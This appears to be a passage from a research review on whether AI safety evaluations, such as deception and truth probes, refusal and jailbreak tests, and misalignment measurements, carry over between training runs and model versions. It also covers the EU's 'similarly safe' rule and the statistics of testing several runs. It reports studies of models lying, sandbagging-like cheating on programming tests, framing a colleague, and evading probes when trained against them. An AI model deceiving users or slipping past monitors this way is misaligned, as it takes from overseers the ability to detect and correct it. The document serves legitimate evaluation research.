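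Such a rotation does little harm because most of the new direction's length, 82% at 35°, still lies along the old direction. Even before reuse, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so an unchanged AUC can mean that a probe's faults carried over too.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found a similar result for truth probes. When moved between the base, fine-tuned and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they performed about as well as each version's own probe on six datasets. These probes separate true statements from false ones, which is different from detecting that a model is lying.

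*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also applied fixed truth probes to fine-tuned versions of two models and tracked how the probes' scores drifted. The probes had first reached AUCs of 0.947 and 0.966 on held-out datasets. These AUCs measure generalisation to new data, not to a new model.

Some probes don't carry over well even between models that share a base. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes generalised much better to sycophantic lies in base models than in chat models, because post-training had moved the representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of truth and falsehood. A probe could therefore score as well on plain factual statements in a chat model as in its base, but miss more of the lies the chat model tells to please a user.

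How well a probe transfers also depends on the token position it uses. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for who had written a text transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they used activations from the text itself, but with more loss at the position where the model forms its answer.

Further training can also make a probe obsolete. Dingeto's probes fell to near chance within 1,500 additional training steps, although the network still contained the information. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful text while the network was being trained against it, though a new probe would still have separated harmful from harmless text.

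Within one run, a direction extracted early in training can still work later, even if its cosine with the final direction is low. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy from many checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The earliest usable vectors, from about 0.2% of the way through pretraining, still steered the finished chat model, although their cosine with the final vectors was only about 0.3. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 0.3 is far above chance, unlike the cosines between separate runs.

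### Shared features and attention heads in misaligned models

Fine-tuned models with emergent misalignment also have much in common internally when they start from the same model. In a preliminary check, researchers fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on bad medical advice with three seeds each and listed the 200 autoencoder features that changed most in each run. Roughly three quarters of the features were on the list for all three seeds. Most other work on shared features does not vary the fine-tuning seed.

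Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each model, they ranked 368 heads by how strongly each pushed activations towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas two random sets of five would share 0.07 heads on average.

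These heads also affected behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

All three models used the same training seed, so the experiment shows that the heads recur across datasets but, as Haseeb and Tahir note, not that they recur across independent training seeds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a similar point about shared misalignment directions, noting that the models compared were all small modifications of one released checkpoint. Fine-tuning from a common starting point can reuse existing structure, which a separate pretraining run might put in different heads.

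### Training the probe again on one model

Probes from different runs can't be expected to agree better than probes refitted on the same model, so repeatability on one model sets a baseline for comparing runs. For simple linear probes, this baseline is high. *MIRAGE* (2026) used three seeds to refit a probe that detects whether a model is encoding text. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998, and the AUC varied by at most 0.006.

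Luikham's deception probes were nearly as repeatable. Three seeds gave an AUC of 0.981 for spontaneous lies, with a half-range of 0.008. All three used the same Llama model, so they provide no information about another training run.

Changing the training examples affected the probe's performance much more than changing the seed. When Luikham trained the probe on instructed lies instead of spontaneous ones, its AUC on spontaneous lies fell to 0.918. A version that also identified the type of deception recognised 92.5% of spontaneous fabrications after training on spontaneous lies, but only 16.4% after training on instructed ones.

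*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. The pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the layer explained 2.7%. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard truth probe performed close to chance on models playing characters with false beliefs. It improved markedly when the researchers moved it to the token that ends the model's turn.

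Probes can also be underspecified, like the BERT classifiers that scored alike on ordinary tests but differed on swapped sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on simple statements without the word "not". The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on, but between the fourth and tenth layers they had an AUC near zero on negated statements, classifying true ones as false and false ones as true. Probes from middle layers worked on both kinds.

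*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) suggests a reason for such failures. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions that a deception probe weighted most heavily seemed to capture surface features of its training data, while the directions that worked on other datasets captured a more abstract contrast. If surface features differ between runs, a reused probe could fail even if both runs represent deception similarly.

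Sparse autoencoders are less repeatable than linear probes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Only 30% of the features were shared. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 91.8% of features in dictionaries of 512 features, but for 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768. With a stricter matching rule, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found matches for fewer than 4%.

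Features that don't recur may matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Kurochkin, 2026) found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones responded mainly to rare surface patterns, and groups of them covered the same region of activation space in each autoencoder but divided it differently. Still, someone who finds a "deception feature" in one training run and can't find it in the next should first check whether it recurs in a second autoencoder trained on the original model.

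### The missing experiment on honesty

No published study appears to have trained an honesty probe on several pretraining runs of the same recipe, so there is no direct evidence on how well a probe works when it is reused on another run or retrained for it. Work on truth directions, autoencoders and deception probes has mostly varied the examples, the layer, the model family or the probe's own seed.

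We can't infer from the refusal results how consistently separate pretraining runs represent truth, because the models that Chang and colleagues compared all learned to refuse from the same post-training examples, whereas truth directions come from pretraining. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes on a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B separated true statements from false ones perfectly, while probes on the same network with random weights had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58. Separate pretraining runs may represent truth more consistently than refusal, because they learn from the same facts, or less consistently, because they don't also learn it from shared post-training examples.

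There is indirect evidence that retraining the probe would usually work. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes for whether an answer is correct on 11 models from several developers. If the method works on models that differ so much, it would be surprising if it failed entirely on a new seed. Problems might still arise when probes are applied to other datasets. Over three seeds that changed the data splits and sampling, the AUC had a standard deviation below 0.02 for ten of the models, but when the probes were applied to other datasets, two models had a standard deviation of about 0.20.

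The evidence on reuse is weaker. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions for detecting the trigger generalised well between sleeper agents with the same base model, but not across base models, which differed in more than their seeds.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, avoided the problem of different coordinates by describing each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Rotating a model's activations leaves these similarities unchanged. A lie probe trained on one of three model families had an average AUC of 0.933 on the other two. The lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, which may explain some of this success. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3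 collapsed or reversed. Nyoma couldn't tell whether the Phi-3 failures came from removing the length difference or from Phi-3's unusual sensitivity to the padding.

The missing experiment wouldn't require new pretraining, because Van der Wal and colleagues have released their 50 pretraining runs and Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their safety-trained models. Researchers could train a truth probe on each run, apply it to the others with and without alignment, and compare the differences between runs with the differences between repeated probes on one model. These models have at most a billion parameters, so they would suit tests of simple truth and falsehood better than tests of the strategic lies that deception probes are meant to catch.

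## How developers and regulators reuse results from one model for another

Developers often test one set of weights and use the result to support a claim about another, because testing every version in full would take too long. How well the result carries over depends largely on how much training separates the two. A later checkpoint of the same run has usually changed least, a variant with different post-training may have changed more, and a model from a new pretraining run shares no training with the tested model.

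Sometimes results are reused between two products built on the same underlying model. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar, because they are the same underlying model. In the system card, Anthropic also applied Mythos 5's results on resisting malicious attacks to Fable 5 "by extension". The newest pair also shares one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Training seeds can't affect this inference because no separate training run is involved, but the two products' different safeguards can.

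### A later checkpoint of the same run

OpenAI's system card for its reasoning model o1 (OpenAI, 2024) covers two checkpoints. External red-teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave, tested a near-final checkpoint, and OpenAI ran its preparedness evaluations, which check for dangerous capabilities, on the same one. It ran its refusal and jailbreak tests on the version released on 5 December 2024, which was better at following instructions and formatting requests. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because these were incremental post-training improvements and the base model was unchanged.

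OpenAI added this explanation on 19 December, two weeks after publishing the card. On 17 December it had launched an improved o1, which the card doesn't cover. For a later model, o3-mini, OpenAI again used a near-final checkpoint for red teaming and for two persuasion tests with human participants, and ran everything else on the final model.

An unchanged base model is a good reason to reuse a result only if the later post-training changed little. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a new post-training seed barely changed which jailbreaks worked, but new safety data changed this a great deal. Lu and colleagues found that training for helpfulness can also weaken refusals, so an update that improves instruction following could still do harm. OpenAI's refusal tests on the release checkpoint would have caught weakened refusals on the requests they covered.

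The dangerous-capability results may understate the danger, because the weaker checkpoint can fail a test simply by following instructions poorly. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, gave this explanation for o1's low preparedness scores in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. Roon also wrote that these evaluations are meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off their capabilities. But an understated score is a bigger problem when the purpose is certification. Mowshowitz concluded that the card described a model substantially worse than the one OpenAI released.

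One result in the o1 card came from o1-preview, an earlier model in the series. OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for deception in the model's reasoning and answers, and GPT-4o flagged 180 of 102,443 responses. OpenAI presented this as a finding about o1, and wrote elsewhere in the card that it had run its tests of the model's written reasoning on the December release. But in describing the method, it wrote that the responses came from o1-preview.

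OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 scored within 1.4 percentage points of each other on the company's three text-only tests of harmful requests. But on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, o1-preview was right 63% of the time and o1 96%. Their similar scores on harmful requests are therefore little reason to expect similar rates of deception.

### Snapshots are not separate runs

Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training and bases its final risk judgement on the release candidate and the trends leading up to it. This is more informative than a single test at the end, because a result that is stable over the last few snapshots will probably hold for a slightly later one, and a trend shows which way the behaviour is moving.

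However, snapshots from one run can't show how a second run would turn out. They all come from the same starting weights, and the late ones all come after the early period in which, as Kwok and colleagues found, a tiny change can alter the course of training. Suppose a recipe's runs fail on 30% of jailbreaks on average, but one run fails on 34%. Its last five snapshots may all fail on about 34%. Averaging them gives a precise estimate for that run, but the estimate is still about 4 points above the recipe's average. Chang and colleagues found deviations of about this size.

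When OpenAI (for o1 and o3-mini) and Anthropic (for Mythos 5.1) describe which weights they tested, they list checkpoints, snapshots and variants, but no second training run of the same recipe. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the training summary in Anthropic's newest card, for the 5.2 models, doesn't differ meaningfully from earlier ones.

### A variant with different post-training

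Anthropic also makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual safeguards. Refusals can hide what a model can do, so these versions help measure dangerous capabilities. For Mythos 5.1, most participants in the chemical and biological red teaming used a helpful-only snapshot that Anthropic calls "earlier (but representative)". Several scores on automated tests about known biological weapons also came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, while the tests about novel weapons used the final model. This is inconsistent with the card's summary of the risk findings, which states that all the evaluations used the final snapshot.

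The helpful-only snapshot was trained less than the released model, and in a different way. Anthropic doesn't explain alongside these results how it established that the snapshot was representative. It does note that one fault red-teamers found, the model's excessive optimism about its own plans, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant.

Small differences between snapshots matter most when a score is close to a threshold. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. A slightly different snapshot might have scored below 0.80. The decision probably wouldn't have changed, because Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to help people make known weapons and applies matching safeguards. Carrying over a finding of danger in this way is cautious, because a mistake means the developer restricts a model more than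 necessary, whereas wrongly reusing a finding of safety leaves people exposed to harm.

Results about refusals can't be carried over from a helpful-only version, because its different post-training changes when it refuses. Smaller changes matter too. In Chang and colleagues' work, new safety data alone changed how often the models failed.

### A different model as the reference

In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic supported its risk assessment partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

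Anthropic routinely makes comparisons like this. It regularly publishes a risk report covering all its models, and each new system card describes how the new model changes that assessment. For some models that don't advance the capability frontier, Anthropic may skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the results are unlikely to change its conclusion.

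A conclusion that depends on a reference model may need revising when the developer learns more about that model. By 1 September 2026, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

OpenAI's recent documents suggest that it runs new tests even for closely related models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but still has its own sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and deceptive interactions with users. So does OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two existing models. Related models can also receive different ratings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" category for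 AI self-improvement but GPT-6.2 Sol below it.

Experiments that repeat pretraining give only a rough minimum for how much two released models differ, because released models usually differ in data, size or post-training as well as in seed. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, separate runs of one recipe resembled each other much more than they resembled the released OLMo 2 model. Even closely related releases can differ in how they respond to plain harmful requests. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

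### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union has a formal rule for such comparisons in its Code of Practice. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the current threshold for such models as 10²⁵ computing operations in training.

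*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), in the July 2025 text of that chapter, reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, always including these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each comparison is between one version of each model, so a result for one version doesn't automatically cover the others.

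To serve as the reference, a model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. Models released before the Code's publication are exempt from this requirement. The developer must also know enough about the reference's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers have this knowledge of their own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference's risk is unacceptable.

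The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After looking for risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks", all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
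3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be reasonably foreseen to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also include a wide enough safety margin to allow for measurement errors and missing information. If a model qualifies, the following duties no longer apply.

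| Ordinary duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model before release (Appendix 3.5) | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Give external evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5) | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Update the model's report to the AI Office every six months, if it is among the developer's most capable models (Measure 7.6) | If the model qualifies on every identified risk |
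| Publish a summary of the model's report where this is needed to assess or reduce risk (Measure 10.2) | If the model qualifies |
| Publish a summary of the developer's safety framework where this is needed (Measure 10.2) | If all the developer's models qualify |

The developer still has to run internal evaluations, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also justify to the AI Office its claim that the model and its reference model meet the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

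Under a separate provision for versions of the same model, developers need not repeat parts of an earlier risk assessment that are "still appropriate". This could allow them to reuse results from a near-final checkpoint, as OpenAI did for o1. But if further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies, they must reassess the model and update their report before releasing the change.

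### Whether matching scores would reveal a difference

A model from a second training run of the same recipe would probably qualify as similarly safe. It would have the same design, data and safety training as the first model, and the developer would know of no difference between them unless the benchmarks revealed one.

The benchmarks are a reasonable check for dangerous capabilities. The second condition requires scores no higher than the reference model's, which suits tests where a higher score means a more dangerous model. Capability scores also usually vary little between seeds, as they did on most benchmark tasks in the DataDecide project.

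Small benchmarks make the comparison noisy, though. Suppose a reference model and a retrained copy are equally capable, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions in a 300-question benchmark. If each of those questions is equally likely to favour either model, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(0.2/300), or about 2.6 percentage points. On five such benchmarks, the copy would score no higher than the reference on all five only about 5% of the time. For the copy to pass all five 95% of the time, the comparison would have to let it score up to about 6 points higher on each, which is hard to call negligible. With 10,000 questions per benchmark, a margin of about 1 point would be enough, but a test that large is hardly light-weight.

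Changing a test can also change which model scores higher. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version of a virology benchmark, but 0.59 and 0.55 on the updated version. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but under a strict reading of the rule, they would determine which model could serve as the other's reference. Developers can disregard minor increases, so many close cases will probably depend more on their judgement than on the scores.

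Matching scores are much weaker evidence about refusals and other safety behaviour. The BERT copies trained by McCoy and colleagues had matching scores on the ordinary test but differed widely on one type of sentence. Developers could use a refusal benchmark to detect a large enough difference in average failure rates, but they would have to compare answers prompt by prompt to find that two runs fail on different jailbreaks. Models with matching scores may also respond differently to further training, as the checkpoints of Lu and colleagues did.

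The third condition could cover some of these differences, because it includes tendencies and safeguards. The results of Chang and colleagues make it foreseeable that a new run will have partly different weak points. But the condition concerns only a material increase in risk, and different weak points don't necessarily make a model more dangerous. The new run may resist jailbreaks better or worse than the reference model, and a developer who hasn't tested this won't know which.

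The evidence also comes from models far smaller than those the rule covers. Pretraining one of the models used by Chang and colleagues took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The EU's threshold is more than 16,000 times higher. Separate runs at that scale might be more alike or less alike.

### The case for the rule

Full assessments take time, and developers release models quickly. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most model evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. The Terra addendum and the update on Sol and Luna came out between them, so the four documents were 25 days apart on average. Evaluations can overlap, but repeating all of them for every release would occupy a large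 share of the available experts. The Code allows for cases where a developer can't find a qualified external evaluator.

Exempting models that add little risk gives outside evaluators more time for models with new capabilities. To qualify, a developer has to consider new ways of causing harm, compare safeguards and defend its reasoning to the AI Office, as well as compare benchmark scores. Much of what evaluators learn from one model is likely to apply to a closely related one. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the most effective jailbreaks against one training run usually worked against another, so an outside team's work on the reference model would also reveal many of the new model's weaknesses.

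These arguments are strongest for risks that depend mainly on a model's capabilities, such as helping make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They are weaker for loss of control, which also depends on tendencies such as deception and resistance to oversight. These tendencies can differ between seeds. For example, the rate of framing a colleague differed between the two runs of Golechha and colleagues. Because the comparison is separate for each risk, a developer could use the exemption for cyberattacks and still have external evaluators test the new model for loss of control.

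## How many runs to test, and what to do when they disagree

A developer has to run a training recipe more than once to learn whether it reliably produces safe models. Each pass-or-fail verdict adds little evidence. If three runs all pass a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on the recipe's failure rate is still 63%. Scores give more information than verdicts, but the developer has to know how much of their variation comes from the runs and how much from the test.

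### Four sources of variation

A safety score could have come out differently if the model had given other answers to the same prompts, or if the developer had chosen other prompts, used another seed for post-training, or used a model from another pretraining run.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two. Let *A* be the result of one answer to a randomly chosen prompt *x*, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Its variance is

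Var(*A*) = Var over *x* of E[*A* | *x*] + E over *x* of Var(*A* | *x*).

The first term measures how much the refusal rate varies from prompt to prompt, and the second measures how much the answers to a single prompt vary. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the error from the second term. Testing more runs on the same prompts doesn't reveal the error from the first, because every run gets the same easy and hard prompts. Wang notes that the choice of questions doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those particular questions. That could describe a developer checking a fixed list of known jailbreaks, but not one who wants to know how a model handles jailbreaks in general.

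A model's answers can vary even when its weights stay the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four released models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five sampling seeds each, and a judge model labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had answers with different labels.

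Those percentages include prompts on which only one of the 20 answers differed, and part of the variation comes from changing the temperature. But 9.5% of prompts received different labels even at temperature zero. A single answer matched the majority label of the 20 answers 92.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.0% with three answers per prompt and to 97.8% with ten.

Comparing two runs using one answer per prompt would be misleading. If a single answer matches the majority label 92.4% of the time, two answers from the same weights will have different labels on between 7.6% and 15.2% of prompts, so two identical models would appear to disagree that often. Before attributing a disagreement to the seed, a developer has to collect enough answers to make this noise small, or correct for it as Chang and colleagues did.

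Sampling noise matters less for an average over many prompts, because it mostly cancels out. The table shows how much each source contributed to the average failure rate on jailbreaks in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, in percentage points on their judge's scale. The figure for the choice of prompts is a rough calculation from the variation between prompts, and it may be too low because many prompts share a wrapper.

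| Source | Standard deviation | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers (20 per prompt) | 0.15 | More answers or more prompts |
| Choice of prompts (3,212) | about 0.6 | More prompts |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 | More post-training runs |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 | More pretraining runs |

Sampled answers and the choice of prompts add much more variation in a small test. With 200 prompts and one answer to each, they would each contribute about 2.5 points, nearly as much as a new pretraining run.

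Giving both runs the same prompts makes a difference between them easier to detect, because a hard set of prompts then lowers both scores. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions. If two models each answer every question once and their results are not compared question by question, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many answers to each question reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

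On capability tests, runs often differ by less than the test's margin of error. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the ten scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, while the margin of error for a single model was 0.93 points at 95% confidence. On each of the 14 tests, the standard deviation was smaller than the margin of error.

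The comparison is lenient, however, because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. On five of the 14 tests, the standard deviation between seeds was larger than one standard error. All ten models also saw the data in the same order, so the experiment leaves out one source of variation between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning, found that repeating the training with new seeds produced variation about twice as large as the sampling error researchers usually report. A test's ordinary error bar therefore may not cover the difference between two runs.

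### What a series of passes can rule out

Suppose a fraction *q* of a recipe's runs would fail a test. The probability that *m* independent runs all pass is (1 − *q*)^*m*. The largest *q* that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound on the share of failing runs:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*).

| Runs tested, all passing | Upper bound on the share of runs that would fail |
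|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 95% bound for one run means that a single pass, with no other information, can't rule out failure in most other runs, not that such failure is likely. The runs also have to be independent. Ten models with separate post-training but a shared base model support a claim about that base model, not about the next pretraining run.

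Developers usually know more than the formula uses, such as the margin by which a run passed. Suppose a recipe's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, about what Chang and colleagues found for a single model. The difference between two runs' scores then has a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. If the developers know nothing else about the recipe's average, a second run has about a 5% chance of failing when the first passed by 8 points, and about a 34% chance when the first passed by 2.

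This calculation needs an estimate of the variation between runs. One run can't provide that estimate, so it has to come from similar recipes. The calculation also assumes a normal distribution, which would be badly wrong for runs that split into two groups, as some of those trained by Zhao and colleagues did.

Earlier recipes can also help estimate how often two runs of the same recipe receive different verdicts. If a developer had trained each of 20 recipes twice and the two runs had always received the same verdict, the formula would give an upper bound of 14% on the share of recipes whose runs disagree. This would be affordable with small models. The bound would apply to a new recipe only if it resembled the earlier ones, and a recipe for a much larger model might not.

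### How precisely a few runs measure a recipe

Researchers who compare recipes need to estimate each recipe's average score. If they pretrain *n* base models and post-train each one *k* times, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_B²/*n* + σ_P²/(*nk*)),

where σ_B is the standard deviation due to the pretraining run and σ_P the standard deviation due to the post-training seed, including sampling noise. Repeating post-training reduces only the second term. Chang and colleagues calculated the following standard errors, in percentage points.

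| Base models | 1 post-training seed each | 2 seeds each | 4 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Two base models with one post-training seed each give a more precise estimate than one base model with four seeds, although the confidence intervals for the two precision figures overlap. Reaching a standard error of 1 point would take 12 base models with one seed each, and it would be impossible with fewer than eight base models, however many post-training seeds each had.

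An error of 3.44 points is about as large as the differences between the 25 recipes, whose averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Chang and colleagues compared single models from two different recipes, and in 23.4% of comparisons the model with the higher failure rate came from the recipe with the lower six-model average. This happened 45% of the time when the two averages were less than a point apart and 0.6% of the time when they were at least 8 points apart. The six-model averages are also estimates, so some of these single-model comparisons may have ranked the recipes correctly.

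Testing more pretraining runs also shows more reliably which jailbreaks tend to work on a recipe's models. Reliability, where 1 means a perfect match with the recipe's average refusal profile, was 0.76 for one model's profile and 0.90 for the average of three models from separate pretraining runs. By the same formula, extra post-training runs on a single base model would raise reliability to at most about 0.82, however many were added.

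### Counting runs instead of answers

All the answers from one run share whatever its seed changed, so they can't be treated as independent observations, even if there are thousands of them. Suppose runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a researcher collects 10,000 answers from each of four runs. The average of the four has a standard error of at least 2.5 points. Treating the 40,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of at most 0.25 points, which is at least ten times too small.

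Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, report their main results both ways. They rewarded Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for passing programming tests that it could pass only by cheating, and the model became broadly misaligned. They tested whether they could prevent this by first training the model on invented documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The error bars in their main figure pool the evaluation samples from all runs, which they warn can understate the variation between runs.

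In a second analysis, they gave each run a single score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more misalignment. The five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the documents had apparently increased misalignment.

Jose and Stastny tested this with a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the difference for every other way of dividing the scores between the two groups. Nine runs can be split into groups of five and four in 126 ways, and no other split gives as large a difference, so *p* = 1/126, or about 0.008, the lowest value possible with nine runs.

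The same reasoning sets a minimum number of runs per condition. There are 20 ways to split six runs into two groups of three, and the most extreme difference occurs once in each direction, so the lowest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three runs per condition, this test cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect. With four runs per condition, the *p*-value can be as low as 0.03.

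A permutation test on run scores treats the prompts as fixed. Sellam and colleagues designed the *multi-bootstrap* to account for the choice of prompts and the choice of seeds together. It works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of pretraining seeds at random from those available, as many as there are in total. Each seed can be drawn more than once, so some appear several times and others not at all.
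2. Draw a sample of test items in the same way.
3. Average the scores of the drawn seeds on the drawn items. If a pretraining run has several fine-tuned models, average over those first.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the averages estimates the error in the original average.

They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender stereotypes in BERT with text in which they had swapped the gender of the pronouns. The first method continued training the 25 existing models on this text, and the second pretrained 25 new models on it from scratch. The average correlation between the models' stereotypes and real employment figures was 0.256 with the first method and 0.192 with the second.

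The *p*-value for this difference in favor of pretraining on the new text was 0.005 when Sellam and colleagues resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the 60 occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The 25 seeds were enough to show a difference on those 60 occupations, but there were too few occupations to show that it would hold for others.

Comparing each model with its own treated version can make an effect much easier to detect. The original models' stereotype correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so comparing one untreated model with one unrelated treated model would have shown very little about the treatment's effect. Sellam and colleagues compared each model with the version produced by training it further, and found that the correlation fell by 0.162 on average (*p* = 0.001). A developer testing a new safety stage could similarly apply it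 to several base models and measure the change in each.

With only three seeds, the multi-bootstrap underestimates the variance between seeds by a third on average, and with one it can't detect any. It estimates the uncertainty in a recipe's average score, so a developer who needs to know how often a single run fails still has to look at each run's score.

### What more runs cost

Chang and colleagues cite 15,000 processor-hours for pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the 59 passing runs needed for a 5% bound would take 885,000 processor-hours, and the largest commercial models take far more compute to pretrain.

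Repeating post-training takes much less computing time than repeating pretraining. For the billion-parameter models of Chang and colleagues, one pretraining run took about 25 times as much computing time as one post-training run. A developer who already has one finished model could post-train its base model three more times in about 90 processor-hours, which would reduce the standard error from 3.44 to 2.93 points. Pretraining two more base models and post-training each once would reduce the standard error to 1.99 points, but would take about 1,550 processor-hours.

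The cheaper experiment, repeating only post-training, is good enough if the developer's next release will come from the same saved base model, because variation between pretraining runs then doesn't matter. If the developer plans to pretrain again, this experiment leaves out what was probably the larger source of variation in average failure rates, and by far the larger source of differences in which jailbreaks worked.

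When training with many seeds takes too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much the score varies among the last few checkpoints of one run instead. These checkpoints show whether the score has settled, but not how another run would turn out. Before relying on this substitute for a large model, researchers could measure the variation across checkpoints and across seeds in small models and check how closely the two match.

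### Testing the new weights

The simplest response to disagreement between runs is to test the exact weights that the developer will release. This requires no assumptions about other seeds, and automated tests take little computing time compared with training. Chang and colleagues needed about 1.9 processor-hours per model to generate and judge 20 answers to each of more than 6,000 prompts, about 0.25% of the time it took to pretrain and post-train one model.

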